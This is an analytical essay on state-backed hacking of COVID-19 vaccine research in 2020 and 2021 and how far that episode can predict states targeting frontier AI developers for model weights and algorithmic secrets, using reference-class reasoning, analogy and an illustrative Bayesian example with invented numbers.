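# Limits of the pandemic vaccine analogy for predicting state targeting of AI developers

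## What did states do to vaccine research in 2020, and why is it cited about AI developers?

Vaccine hacking refers to actual and attempted state-backed intrusions against organisations that researched COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, mainly in 2020 and 2021. Governments, security companies and journalists attributed these operations to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. People also cite the episode to argue that, because states hacked drug companies for vaccine data, the same states should be expected to hack the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The strength of that argument depends first on what the hackers did in 2020, and the public record of that is less complete than headlines at the time made it seem.

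A state hacking group is a team of hackers that works for a government, or that outside analysts assess to work for one. Some groups belong to an intelligence service, while others are contractors, or freelancers who also steal for themselves. Analysts recognise a group by its tools, servers and habits, but they often use different names for the same group. The Russian group APT29, for example, is also called "the Dukes" and "Cozy Bear". Attributing a group to a government is a judgement, usually made with a stated level of confidence, and the accused government usually denies it.

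It matters how far each operation got. Scanning a company's network or sending its staff a fake login page is an attempt. Getting inside the network is an intrusion. A theft is confirmed only if data left the network and someone in a position to know, such as the victim, has said so.

### The cases

The earliest dated activity was Chinese, if US prosecutors are right. In July 2020 they charged two men, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, over a hacking campaign that lasted more than ten years and had hundreds of victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Two Chinese Hackers Working With the Ministry of State Security Charged*, the pair stole terabytes of data, working partly for their own profit and partly for that ministry, a Chinese intelligence service. Only a small part of the case concerns COVID-19. Prosecutors say the two men scouted the network of a Massachusetts biotech firm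 in January 2020, looked for weak points at a Maryland firm less than a week after it announced COVID-19 work, and later probed a Californian company developing test kits and a firm researching antiviral drugs. The prosecutors did not accuse them of obtaining any coronavirus research, as the Associated Press noted in *U.S. accuses Chinese hackers in targeting of covid-19 research* (2020). A day later, Kissick (2020), in *Justice Department Charges Two Chinese Nationals with COVID-Related Hacking*, described the charges as covering the theft of terabytes of COVID-19 research data, but that volume was the total stolen over the whole campaign, across many industries.

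In a second Chinese case, Italy extradited Xu Zewei, an alleged contract hacker, to the United States in April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, alleges that on about 19 February 2020 Xu told an officer of the Shanghai State Security Bureau that he had broken into the network of a research university in Texas. It also alleges that about three days later the officer directed him to the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19, and that Xu later confirmed he had their contents. Xu pleaded not guilty, and China's foreign ministry accused Washington of fabricating the case, as the Korean journalist 김 (2026) reported in *‘코로나19 연구자료 탈취 시도’ 중국인 해커, 미국 인도*.

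In April 2020, Tonya Ugoretz, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said the bureau had seen reconnaissance and "some intrusions", especially at institutions that had publicly identified themselves as working on the disease (Vavra, 2020, *Coronavirus scientists are big targets for foreign cyber-espionage, FBI says*). The FBI did not name the victims, but the Maryland firm had publicly identified itself as doing such work.

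Also in April 2020, hackers with links to Iran targeted the US drugmaker Gilead Sciences, whose antiviral remdesivir was then the only treatment shown to help COVID-19 patients. They sent a fake email login page to a top executive in legal and corporate affairs, and a researcher who investigated the attacks said the group impersonated journalists in messages to staff. The link to Iran is based on the hackers' servers, which had been used in earlier attacks by a suspected Iranian group known as Charming Kitten. Reuters could not determine whether any attempt succeeded, on whose behalf the hackers were acting, or why, according to its report, carried by Fox Business as *Iran-linked hackers targeted Gilead Sciences*. Iran's mission to the United Nations denied involvement. Winterford's *Why spies are targeting vaccine research* reports that an unidentified foreign hacker broke into a Canadian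 biopharmaceutical company the same month, and that the Canadian government judged the intruder was almost certainly trying to steal intellectual property.

The best-known case is Russian. On 16 July 2020 Britain, Canada and the United States jointly warned about APT29, a hacking group that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its Canadian counterpart assessed to be almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services. According to the NCSC's *Advisory* (2020), the group had targeted organisations developing vaccines in all three countries throughout 2020, and was "highly likely" trying to steal information about development and testing. FCW's *U.S., U.K., Canada warn that Russian intelligence targeting COVID vaccine data* (2020) explains that the hackers got in through deceptive emails and recently published software flaws, then installed custom malware to copy files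 out. An Associated Press report carried by PBS said it was unclear whether the group had stolen any information, and officials suggested that the attacks had not been hugely successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. Moscow denied responsibility, The Washington Times (2020) reported.

Four months later, in November 2020, Microsoft, in *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop*, reported attacks on seven prominent companies in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Most were vaccine makers with products in clinical trials. A Russian group, which Microsoft called Strontium, tried to guess passwords through thousands or millions of rapid login attempts. A variant of this method, password spraying, tries a few common passwords against many accounts; the US Cybersecurity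 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NCSC had been investigating its use against healthcare bodies earlier that year. One North Korean group, Zinc, posed as recruiters with invented job descriptions, and another, Cerium, posed as World Health Organization staff. Microsoft's security products blocked the majority of the attacks. The company said it had offered help where attacks succeeded, which implies that some did, but it did not say how many or name the victims.

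Two intrusions from the same autumn are better documented. The security company Kaspersky attributed both, with high confidence, to Lazarus, a group that the US government ties to North Korea. On 25 September 2020 the hackers breached a company that was developing a COVID-19 vaccine and already had authorisation to produce and distribute it. They got in by compromising one of its suppliers, a South Korean software firm. On 27 October they compromised two servers at a health ministry body. In both cases the malware gave the hackers nearly complete control of a victim's machine (Kaspersky, *Never enough*, 2020). Kaspersky did not say what, if anything, they took.

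In the remaining case, the victim was a regulator and confirmed the theft itself. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, disclosed a cyberattack. EMA found that the intruders had breached only one software application and mainly sought data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines, including documents that belonged to outside companies. Some of the material then appeared on the internet, including confidential emails from November about the evaluation of vaccines. EMA said the perpetrators had doctored some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. It later explained that the individual emails were authentic, but that someone had selected and combined data from different users and added titles. EMA did not name a culprit. Reuters (2021) reported that the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant,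 citing sources close to the investigation, had blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies.

Other reports rest on similar sourcing. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers ‘Stole Data From Spanish Vaccine Labs’* cites a September 2020 report in the Spanish newspaper El País that Chinese hackers had stolen information from Spanish vaccine laboratories, though it was unclear what they took, when, or how much it mattered. SecurityWeek also cited a Wall Street Journal report of hacking attempts on Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, AstraZeneca and laboratories in South Korea, and attributed them to "cybercriminals" without naming a state.

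### How far the hackers got

The table sorts the main cases by the furthest step that the public evidence supports.

| Furthest step | Case | Who stands accused |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | US biotech and diagnostics firms, from January 2020 | Li and Dong, for themselves and Chinese state security |
| Attempt, outcome unknown | Gilead, April 2020 | Hackers with links to Iran |
| Attempts, theft unclear | Vaccine developers in three countries, 2020 | APT29, Russia |
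| Attempts, a minority successful | Seven companies, reported November 2020 | One Russian and two North Korean groups |
| Intrusion | Canadian biopharmaceutical company, April 2020 | An unnamed foreign hacker |
| Intrusions | Vaccine maker and health ministry body, autumn 2020 | Lazarus, North Korea |
| Theft, alleged in court | Texas university, February 2020 | Xu, for Chinese state security |
| Theft, from unnamed sources | Spanish laboratories, reported September 2020 | Chinese hackers |
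| Theft, confirmed by the victim | EMA, disclosed December 2020 | Nobody officially; Russia and China in the press |

Few cases offer strong evidence of both theft and a state's involvement. EMA confirmed a theft but did not name the thief. In the APT29 case, three governments agreed on who was responsible, but their officials played down the group's success. The Xu prosecution may eventually provide both kinds of evidence, since the alleged messages between Xu and his supervising officer would establish who sponsored the theft and what was taken, but no jury has heard the case yet.

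Even less is known about what was taken from these networks. EMA mentioned documents and internal emails, and the US prosecutors mentioned researchers' mailboxes. Neither description makes clear whether the thieves got process know-how, the unpublished knowledge of how to manufacture a product reliably and at scale, or only correspondence about how the work was going. One executive with wide access to threat data told Winterford that the theft was so rampant that he could not tell what specific information the attackers had orders to find. A security executive in the same article guessed that the spies just wanted to know whether any of the vaccines worked.

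The hackers may still have stolen research. Spies hide their successes, and victims have reasons to keep quiet about losses. In the first Lazarus case, the hackers had nearly full control of a vaccine maker's computer and could have copied its files. A cautious reading of 2020 is that hackers made many attempts and certainly broke into some systems, and that thefts were probably more common than the confirmed cases but of unknown value.

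### From vaccines to AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have model weights and algorithmic secrets that a state might want. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a finished model. They are stored as very large computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough computing power, without paying for the training. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models more effectively. Some are written down in code and internal documents, and others exist mainly in the heads of the staff.

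A state can get part of the benefit without breaking in. One way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. This requires only the ability to ask the original model questions, not access to its weights. If a model is open-weight, its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, so a state doesn't need to steal them.

The comparison between vaccines and AI dates from the pandemic. In mid-2020 Chris Krebs, then the director of CISA, told Winterford, "I have likened this to the race to Quantum and the race to AI." He said that whoever got the vaccine first could gain a significant advantage in the market and at home, so it was no surprise that every foreign intelligence service was trying to find out who was doing what. Similarly, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Side of Vaccine Nationalism* quotes a September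 2020 New York Times report that "every major spy service around the globe" was trying to learn what the others were doing.

Krebs was reasoning in the opposite direction from the argument about AI developers, however. He took it as familiar that states compete over quantum computing and AI, and used that to explain why spies had turned to vaccines. He was not predicting attacks on AI companies, and his remark is no independent evidence for such a prediction, because it already assumes that AI is something states race for. The argument that starts from the vaccine cases and ends with AI needs steps of its own:

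1. In 2020 and 2021 hackers working for Russia, China and North Korea, and perhaps Iran, tried to break into organisations that were researching COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.
2. They did so because the research was secret, valuable to their governments and reachable over a network.
3. Frontier AI developers hold model weights and algorithmic secrets, which are also secret, valuable to those governments and reachable over a network.
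4. The same governments still have such hackers at their disposal, and nothing since 2020 has given them a strong reason to hold back.
5. Therefore the same governments will try to break into frontier AI developers.

The first premise is sound if it claims only that states tried to steal vaccine research. The evidence is weakest for Iran, because it rests on shared servers and the sponsor of the Gilead emails is still unknown.

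The evidence for the second premise is mixed. The Canadian agency CSE thought it "very likely" that APT29's purpose was to steal vaccine information, and the US National Security Agency saw the campaign as an effort to speed up Russia's own vaccine, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. But these hackers also attack many other targets. APT29 usually targets governments, diplomats, think tanks, and healthcare and energy organisations, and Lazarus's malware infected the health ministry body in the same way as it had infected cryptocurrency businesses in earlier attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Chinese contractors target widely and often obtain information in which their government has no interest. Some vaccine researchers would have been hacked in an ordinary year. The clearest sign that somebody wanted vaccine research in particular is the alleged order of 22 February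 2020, in which an intelligence officer singled out the mailboxes of COVID-19 researchers. If that allegation fails in court, the second premise loses its most specific support, though the agencies' assessments would remain.

There is some direct evidence for the fourth premise, at least about Russia. The allied agencies had warned in July 2020 that APT29 would probably continue. In May 2021 they reported that the group appeared to have reacted to its exposure by changing its techniques, including by adopting a freely available hacking tool called Sliver to try to keep its access. That warning appears in the American Hospital Association's *Advisory* (2021). The group therefore lost some tools to publicity but kept operating. Criminal charges may not stop such spying either. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar of state hacking, told the Associated Press that he was not sure the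 indictment of Li and Dong would get China to stop without other meaningful consequences, because the gains from such spying were too large for many governments to give up.

The third premise introduces AI, and the vaccine cases don't support it. What happened to Gilead and the EMA isn't evidence about whether Russia or North Korea could use a stolen AI model, how soon the model would be out of date, or how hard it would be to get. Those facts have to come from elsewhere, and each may differ from state to state. Even a government that wants what an AI developer has may not need to hack it, because distillation or open-weight models may be an easier way to get most of it.

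The argument's conclusion is only about attempts, whereas people who worry about the security of AI developers usually fear that a hostile state will obtain the weights of a leading model. The vaccine record can't support a prediction that this will happen. The only theft confirmed by a victim was from a regulator. No culprit has been officially named, and the theft is better known for doctored emails than for any help it gave to a rival vaccine. Even for attempts, the argument gives no estimate of how often or when they will happen, and its premises don't establish how well a single wave of hacking predicts what will happen in a different industry.

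## How much can one wave of hacking tell us about the next?

A forecaster who relies on past cases has to decide which cases count. The chosen set is called the reference class, and the forecast usually starts from how often the outcome occurred in that set. But every event belongs to many classes, and the forecast depends on which one the forecaster chooses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

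The vaccine hacking of 2020 fits at least three classes. If it was emergency hacking, one would expect attempts to surge when a crisis starts and decline when it ends. AI developers would then be in most danger if a government came to see AI as an emergency, for instance during a war. If it was theft of commercial research, 2020 was one busy year in a much longer run of theft. AI developers would then face steady, opportunistic theft with or without a crisis, similar to Li and Dong's alleged ten-year campaign. If it was theft of strategic technology, meaning technology that a government expects to decide its military or economic standing, one would expect hackers to choose fewer targets and be prepared to spend years on a single company.

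All three descriptions are accurate, so the facts of 2020 don't settle which class to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but that is little help here. State theft of medical research during a pandemic is a narrow class, with only one well-documented member from the internet age, and it excludes AI developers. A class wide enough to include them also includes many thefts that have little to do with pandemic medical research or AI developers.

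Treating the forecast as just a personal degree of belief does not help either. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, considers doctors who have to estimate one patient's chances, and argues that the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain the estimate. That decision again raises the problem of choosing a reference class. Devanesan follows Hájek (2007), who argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the difficulty arises under every interpretation of probability.

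The choice of precedent can change a forecast a great deal. The *Applied History Manifesto*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a study of the last 500 years that identified 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them, or 75%, ended in war. The manifesto also describes a comparison of the United States and China today with Europe in 1914. Its author came away thinking war in the next decade was more likely than before, "but still unlikely". Part of the gap arises because the 75% has no ten-year limit, and the rest comes from the different precedents the two forecasts used.

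### Arguing from a single case

A forecast based on one past case, rather than a whole class of cases, is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: two things are alike in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, and so the second plausibly has it too. Here, the argument is that AI developers are like vaccine researchers in certain respects, states try to hack vaccine researchers, and so states plausibly try to hack AI developers too.

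Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for when arguments by analogy work. Bartha (2020), a philosopher with his own theory of analogy, agrees that no universal formal scheme exists. Counting similarities does not work. In an example the Stanford entry takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of lines. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. A similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Because Mars is freezing today, it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

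Surface differences matter just as little. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding among different things, whether or not the things are alike. The vaccine comparison can still hold even though a vaccine is a biological product and a model is a computer file.

Whether the 2020 hacking of vaccine research helps predict the targeting of AI developers depends on what caused it. The philosopher Mary Hesse required the known likenesses in an analogy to be causally connected to the feature being inferred. Bartha's test is similar. It involves working out what produced the result in the original case, then checking whether the new case is known to lack it. If it does, he calls that a critical disanalogy, and no number of other likenesses makes up for it. If the hackers came because the research was secret, valuable and reachable over a network, the analogy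 extends to AI developers. If they came because a disease was killing people and shutting down economies at home, it doesn't. Both conditions held in 2020, so the episode can't show which one drew the hackers.

Aristotle described this kind of reasoning from one case to another. In his example, Thebes suffered from its war against neighbouring Phocis, so war against neighbours is bad, so Athens should not fight neighbouring Thebes. The argument infers a general rule from one case and then applies it to a new one. Only the first step is unsafe, because one case always fits several rules. Vaccine hacking fits "states steal whatever valuable research they can reach" and, almost as well, "states steal what they need in an emergency".

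The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a method for officials who make such comparisons under pressure in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), the user first separates what is known, unclear and presumed, then lists similarities and differences. May wanted at least three of each. The manifesto adds that anyone who can't list that many should consult a historian.

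The first step, separating what is known, unclear and presumed, is the more revealing when applied to vaccine hacking. The hackers are known to have tried to break in and sometimes succeeded, but it is unclear what they took. They are presumed to have been drawn by the value of the research, not the emergency. The second step, listing likenesses and differences, is easy. The vaccine and AI cases are alike in secrecy, value, network access and the hackers themselves. They differ in the reasons for wanting the material, how long it stays useful to a thief, how many organisations hold it and how well they guard it. Making these lists is a check against carelessness, but it does not assign weights, so someone still has to decide whether one difference outweighs four likenesses.

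Neustadt and May themselves had reservations about analogy. In *Reasoning from History*, the outline for a Harvard course, May, Neustadt and Zelikow (1996) asked students how anyone can draw general lessons if no two historical events are ever comparable. They recommended tracing an issue's history back to its beginning, which they called a better use of the past than analogy. Applied to AI developers, this would mean studying each state's whole record of stealing technology, with the pandemic as one episode.

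### Seven predictions in place of one

The swine flu scare of 1976 shows what goes wrong when people treat several questions as one. Two recruits at Fort Dix, a US army base, fell ill that year with something like influenza. The virus resembled the one scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). The US government set out to vaccinate every American and reached more than 40 million, but the disease never reappeared (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978, *The Swine Flu Affair*).

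Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Reflections* criticises how David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, put the choice to his superiors. He combined manufacturing the vaccine and injecting the whole population into one decision with one deadline, although only the manufacturing was urgent. Officials spoke of a strong possibility of a pandemic, refused to give a probability, and did not distinguish how far the virus might spread from how severe it might be. The evidence was thin, coming from just three pandemic years (1918, 1957 and 1968). Neustadt and Fineberg advised splitting such a question into its parts and putting a number on each, so people who give different numbers have to explain why.

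"States will target AI developers" combines at least seven predictions, and vaccine hacking supports them very unevenly.

| Prediction | Question about AI developers | Support from vaccine hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Would the government order or tolerate a break-in at a foreign research company? | Strong for Russia, China and North Korea, weaker for Iran |
| Technical ability | Could its hackers get in? | Some: a minimum level of skill in 2020, against different defences |
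| Intensity | How many attempts, by how many people? | Almost none |
| Duration | For how many years? | Almost none |
| Choice of target | Which firms, and which suppliers, partners and regulators? | Some: hackers also went through a supplier and into a regulator |
| Method | How would they try? | Some: fake login pages, guessed passwords, bogus recruiters |
| Success | Would they get the weights or the algorithmic secrets, and could they use them? | Very little |

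A past case best supports claims that someone is willing or able to do something, and one clear instance is enough. It can also suggest where to look, for instance at a target's software suppliers. The methods used in a past case are less informative than they seem, because state hacking groups use the same ones against banks and ministries, so we would have expected them at AI developers anyway.

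Forecasting the intensity, duration and success rate of hacking requires counts of past cases. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many attempts there were in 2020, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate for the vaccine hacking or apply one to AI. By contrast, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Ken Rogoff collected data on 350 financial crises from eight centuries. They had this record to draw on when, according to the manifesto, they warned in late 2008 and early 2009 that US growth could stay stunted for at least five to seven more years.

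Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how often states steal research when an emergency makes it valuable, and starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one emergency and one wave of theft, the middle 90% of the probability lies between 22% and 97%. With 12 outcomes in 16 cases, as in the study of rising powers, the same calculation gives a range of 54% to 88%. That range is still wide, and it assumes that the 16 cases are a fair sample, which is debatable when scholars pick them by hand.

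The Stanford entry also distinguishes two meanings of "plausible". Calling a conclusion plausible may mean that it has some particular degree of probability, or only that it deserves to be taken seriously and investigated. The vaccine analogy easily shows that an attack on an AI developer is plausible in the second sense. That may be enough for a security team deciding whether to plan for state hackers at all, but a team deciding how much to spend needs the probability.

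### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how little the vaccine case helps to distinguish between Aristotle-style rules. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst is weighing two hypotheses about one state: that it steals any foreign research it wants (A), or that it does so only in emergencies (B). The analyst initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and judges that vaccine hacking was 95% likely if A is true and 80% likely if B is true.

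The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Here it is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. The new probability of A is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The analyst's estimate has barely changed because the hacking was nearly certain under A but also likely under B. Now suppose that the analyst starts again from 0.5 and learns that the state stole comparable research in peacetime. That is 90% likely under A and 20% likely under B, so the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and the probability of A rises to 0.82. A single peacetime theft, even one that never made the news, is therefore much stronger evidence for A than the most publicised hacking of the pandemic.

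The result depends on the assumption that an emergency would push a B-type state into hacking 80% of the time. An analyst who put that figure at 40% would get a ratio of about 2.4 and raise the probability of A to 0.70.

Counting the 2020 hacking as three cases, because Russia, China and North Korea all stand accused, would still give much weaker evidence than one peacetime theft. If one hypothesis had to cover all three states, and each state's hacking counted as separate evidence, the three ratios would multiply to about 1.7 and A would reach 0.63. The cases are also hardly separate, because all three states faced the same emergency. Their acting alike is good evidence that the behaviour isn't peculiar to one government, but we can infer little from it about what any of them does without a crisis.

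A single case can still be strong evidence against a hypothesis. Some people might have expected states to leave certain research alone because the whole world stood to gain from it. Under this hypothesis, C, we assign vaccine hacking a probability of only 2%, to allow for mistakes in attribution. If A, B and C each start with a probability of one third, the vaccine evidence changes these to 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01. The episode nearly eliminates the idea that these states would hold back from research of humanitarian value, but it can't establish how often they would target it.

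The pandemic weakened any excuse for stealing vaccine research, but it also gave governments an unusually strong reason to steal it. A state that would rob vaccine laboratories in a pandemic would also rob an AI company if the temptation were at least as strong, but the temptation may be weaker.

How much this evidence changes the forecast for AI developers depends on how likely a B-type state is to target them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an A-type state is 95% likely to try to break in and a B-type state is 30% likely. Before any evidence, the overall chance of an attempt is about 63%. The vaccine case alone raises it to 65%, and the peacetime theft alone raises it to 83%.

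Neustadt and Fineberg's test for experts who refuse to give probabilities was to ask what evidence would make them change course. Evidence of theft without an emergency would be one reason to revise the vaccine argument. Evidence about what each state wants AI models for could be another, because the 30% is a guess about whether a government that steals only under pressure would feel such pressure over AI.

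## Do Russia, Iran and North Korea want AI models for the reasons they wanted vaccine data?

In 2020 every government faced the same deadly disease at the same time. Each needed a vaccine for its population, and for most of that year no vaccine had completed large-scale trials. In May, Axios' *Inside hackers' pivot to medical espionage* pointed out that economies and even elections could depend on a vaccine, and that the first country to have one could earn money by selling it or goodwill by sharing it.

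Scarcity added to the pressure. Countries that could put their own access ahead of global cooperation did so, and the Council on Foreign Relations saw the same rivalry in hacking. North Korea had less access than most countries. In February 2021 it was due to receive about 2 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine through COVAX, an international sharing programme, according to DW's *South Korea* (2021). At two doses each, that was enough for about 4% of its roughly 25 million people. North Korea claimed at the time to have had no cases, though South Korea's intelligence service thought an outbreak likely because goods and people had crossed the Chinese border in early 2020.

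Governments could use stolen vaccine data in several ways. An FBI bulletin quoted by Axios said that many wanted to speed up their own research and clinical trials, and the US National Security Agency thought Russia wanted the same. A September 2020 New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, said that Russia and China may also have wanted to check their own results against others', and that some officials suspected a plan to make the public distrust Western vaccines. Fortune (2020) reported that an official at a security conference that December also mentioned financial gain.

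Russia also wanted vaccine data for prestige. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, cited a German newspaper's view that Russia did not want to be left out of the race and was testing coronavirus drugs by dubious methods to satisfy President Vladimir Putin's wish to look like a world leader in the field. Russia's announcement on 11 August 2020 that it had approved a vaccine immediately raised suspicions that its spies had helped.

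Some of these motives ended with the emergency. Once a country has enough doses, it has little reason to steal the means of making them. But a government that wants prestige, money or a lead over its rivals still wants them after a pandemic, and AI might supply all three. The vaccine case is therefore a better guide to AI if these lasting motives were the main reason states targeted vaccine developers in 2020.

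### How quickly the spies changed targets

There is good evidence that the pandemic itself led states to reassign hackers. Sanger and Perlroth (2020), in *Coronavirus*, reported in May that more than a dozen countries had redeployed military and intelligence hackers to find out how other nations were responding to the virus. Private security firms told them that these countries included South Korea, a US ally, and Vietnam, which was not usually known for hacking. Vietnamese hackers targeted the Chinese officials in charge of the response. South Korean hackers targeted the World Health Organization (WHO) and officials in North Korea, Japan and the United States, apparently by trying to break into their email.

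Vietnam and South Korea are useful cases because neither had much of a reputation for stealing medical research. Their sudden interest therefore probably came from the pandemic rather than from habit. However, they seem to have wanted the truth about infections and containment rather than a vaccine formula. One security executive told Sanger and Perlroth that governments were gathering information on everything from drug research to orders for protective equipment.

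The New York Times report described one of the fastest recent peacetime changes of mission for the world's intelligence agencies. Even NATO intelligence, which normally tracks Russian tanks and terrorist cells, started looking at Russian attempts to steal vaccine research. Most of this evidence comes from unnamed officials or from cybersecurity companies, which have something to gain from alarm. Some of the published numbers also measure something other than attempts to steal vaccine research. In April 2020, Google counted at least a dozen state-backed groups using COVID-19 as bait in their messages, whoever the target was, according to Oxford Analytica's *COVID-19 alters focus of cyberespionage* (2020).

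### When the activity rose and when it faded

The dates below come from government and company reports. They show when people noticed or announced the hacking, which can be well after it happened.

| Date | Reported activity |
|---|---|
| Early February 2020 | US intelligence officials learn of Chinese efforts to get vaccine information |
| March 2020 | The number of servers that control WellMess, a piece of malware used by APT29, begins to rise |
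| April and May 2020 | The FBI reports some intrusions; Britain and the United States issue a joint warning on 5 May; US agencies accuse China by name on 13 May |
| July 2020 | Three governments expose APT29's campaign; US prosecutors charge Li and Dong |
| September 2020 | Officials describe several hacking teams from nearly all the Russian and Chinese intelligence services |
| November and December 2020 | Microsoft reports attacks on seven companies; the EMA discloses its breach; hackers also target vaccine distribution |
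| February 2021 | A South Korean legislator describes North Korean attempts on drugmakers |
| July 2021 | A security company finds more than 30 WellMess servers in use, with unknown targets |
| 2022 | Britain's NCSC refers to Russian vaccine hacking as an event of 2020 |

The well-documented wave of targeting lasted about 13 months, from the first probing of US biotech firms in January 2020 to the South Korean briefing in February 2021. Reports were most frequent between July and December 2020.

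The size of the wave is less clear. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2020* (2020) gives one of the few official counts, reporting that about 200 of the 723 incidents the agency handled in the year to August 2020, or 28%, related to coronavirus. That figure includes attacks by criminals as well as states, and on hospitals as well as laboratories. BNN Bloomberg described a break-in at Hammersmith Medicines Research, a London company that runs clinical trials, as part of a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment. Dearden reported that in November 2020 Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said hostile states were concentrating on vaccine research while criminal groups also hit hospitals, and called the threat ongoing.

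The evidence that the hacking then declined is thin. In a summary of threats from states, the NCSC (2022) put the war in Ukraine first in its entry on Russia and mentioned the attempts to steal vaccine research only as part of Russia's record. That fits a decline, but it also fits a smaller campaign that continued and no longer seemed worth mentioning. The servers found in July 2021 are evidence against a decline, at least for APT29. SecurityWeek reported that RiskIQ, which found them, was highly confident that they were in use but didn't know against whom, so they may have had nothing to do with vaccines.

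Governments disclose hacking campaigns when they catch them but seldom say when one has ended. Some cases take years to become public. Xu reached a US court six years after the alleged theft. A similar theft from 2022 could still be secret.

If the hacking did fade, there are at least two plausible causes. Vaccines became available, so the data lost value, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which gave its intelligence services more urgent work. If the hacking faded because governments no longer needed the data, they should keep targeting AI developers for as long as they feel behind in AI. If it faded because of more urgent work, such work could also interrupt their targeting of AI developers, and they could resume it later.

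Oxford Analytica, a consultancy, predicted in 2020 that as information about treatments spread around the world, spies would return to areas with longer-term strategic and economic advantage. AI is an obvious candidate. The prediction fits what little is known about 2021 and 2022, though Oxford Analytica did not foresee that a war would be part of the reason for the shift.

### How much of it was habit?

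People who were already hacking other targets did much of the vaccine hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Li and Dong targeted solar energy, gaming software, medical device and defence companies before they targeted COVID-19 companies, and that they often returned to earlier victims, sometimes years later. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to steal trade secrets, including source code and the chemical structures of drugs, from at least eight known victims. Investigators first discovered the hacking at the Hanford Site, a U.S. Department of Energy facility.

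WellMess has a similar history. *Malware "WellMess" Targeting Linux and Windows* (2018), from JPCERT/CC, Japan's national centre for responding to computer attacks, described the malware and reported infections in Japanese organisations. The malware let an intruder run commands on a victim's computer and copy files to and from it, which is useful against almost any target. Kaspersky's *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020) says WellMess had been active on and off since that report, in attacks on companies and government bodies in the Middle East and North Africa and on a European IT company. The British, Canadian and US agencies linked the malware to APT29, but Kaspersky had found nothing that tied it to a known group.

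The rise in WellMess servers from March 2020 therefore suggests that an existing operation expanded when the pandemic arrived. The NCSC's July 2020 advisory explains how a group can change targets so quickly. APT29 scans widely for computers with known security flaws and breaks into many that hold nothing it currently wants. The agencies that issued it thought the group might keep the stolen passwords in case those systems became relevant later. It would then already have a way into a hospital or university network that seemed worthless in 2019 but became valuable during the pandemic.

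The question "habit or emergency?" is therefore slightly misleading. The hackers, their tools and perhaps some of their access existed before the emergency, which changed their targets. Oxford Analytica similarly described the Chinese activity as a change in focus rather than tactics.

Habit influences some countries' choice of targets more than others', and it influences China's a lot. Bill Evanina, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, said in May 2020 that going after vaccine research would be in line with Chinese behaviour over more than a decade (Michigan Public's *U.S. Officials*). Hackers known as Wicked Panda, or APT41, had reportedly targeted the German drugmaker Bayer on China's behalf in 2018. China has long denied involvement in corporate espionage.

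According to Oxford Analytica, the Iranian-backed Mabna Institute spent five years copying research data from 320 universities in a campaign that came to light in 2018. The campaign took place in ordinary times, and in the earlier worked example, theft in ordinary times was much stronger evidence than theft in an emergency. The Mabna campaign is therefore more useful for predicting what Iran will do about AI research than the fake login page sent to Gilead.

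Russia and North Korea also have long hacking records, but those records are less directly relevant to commercial research. Russia's APT29 goes back to about 2008 and had targeted universities before the pandemic, according to CEPA, though it mainly collects political intelligence. North Korean hackers have mostly stolen money to get around sanctions. For both countries, hacking vaccine research looks more like a change of target.

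### What a stolen AI model would add

A government that stole vaccine data in 2020 still had to turn it into a vaccine, but it had no easier way to get one. Anyone can rent access to a great deal of AI, and hackers do. Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, concluded from his company's 2026 study of Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Chinese groups that hackers working for a state can benefit from the best models without having any of their own, according to LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*.

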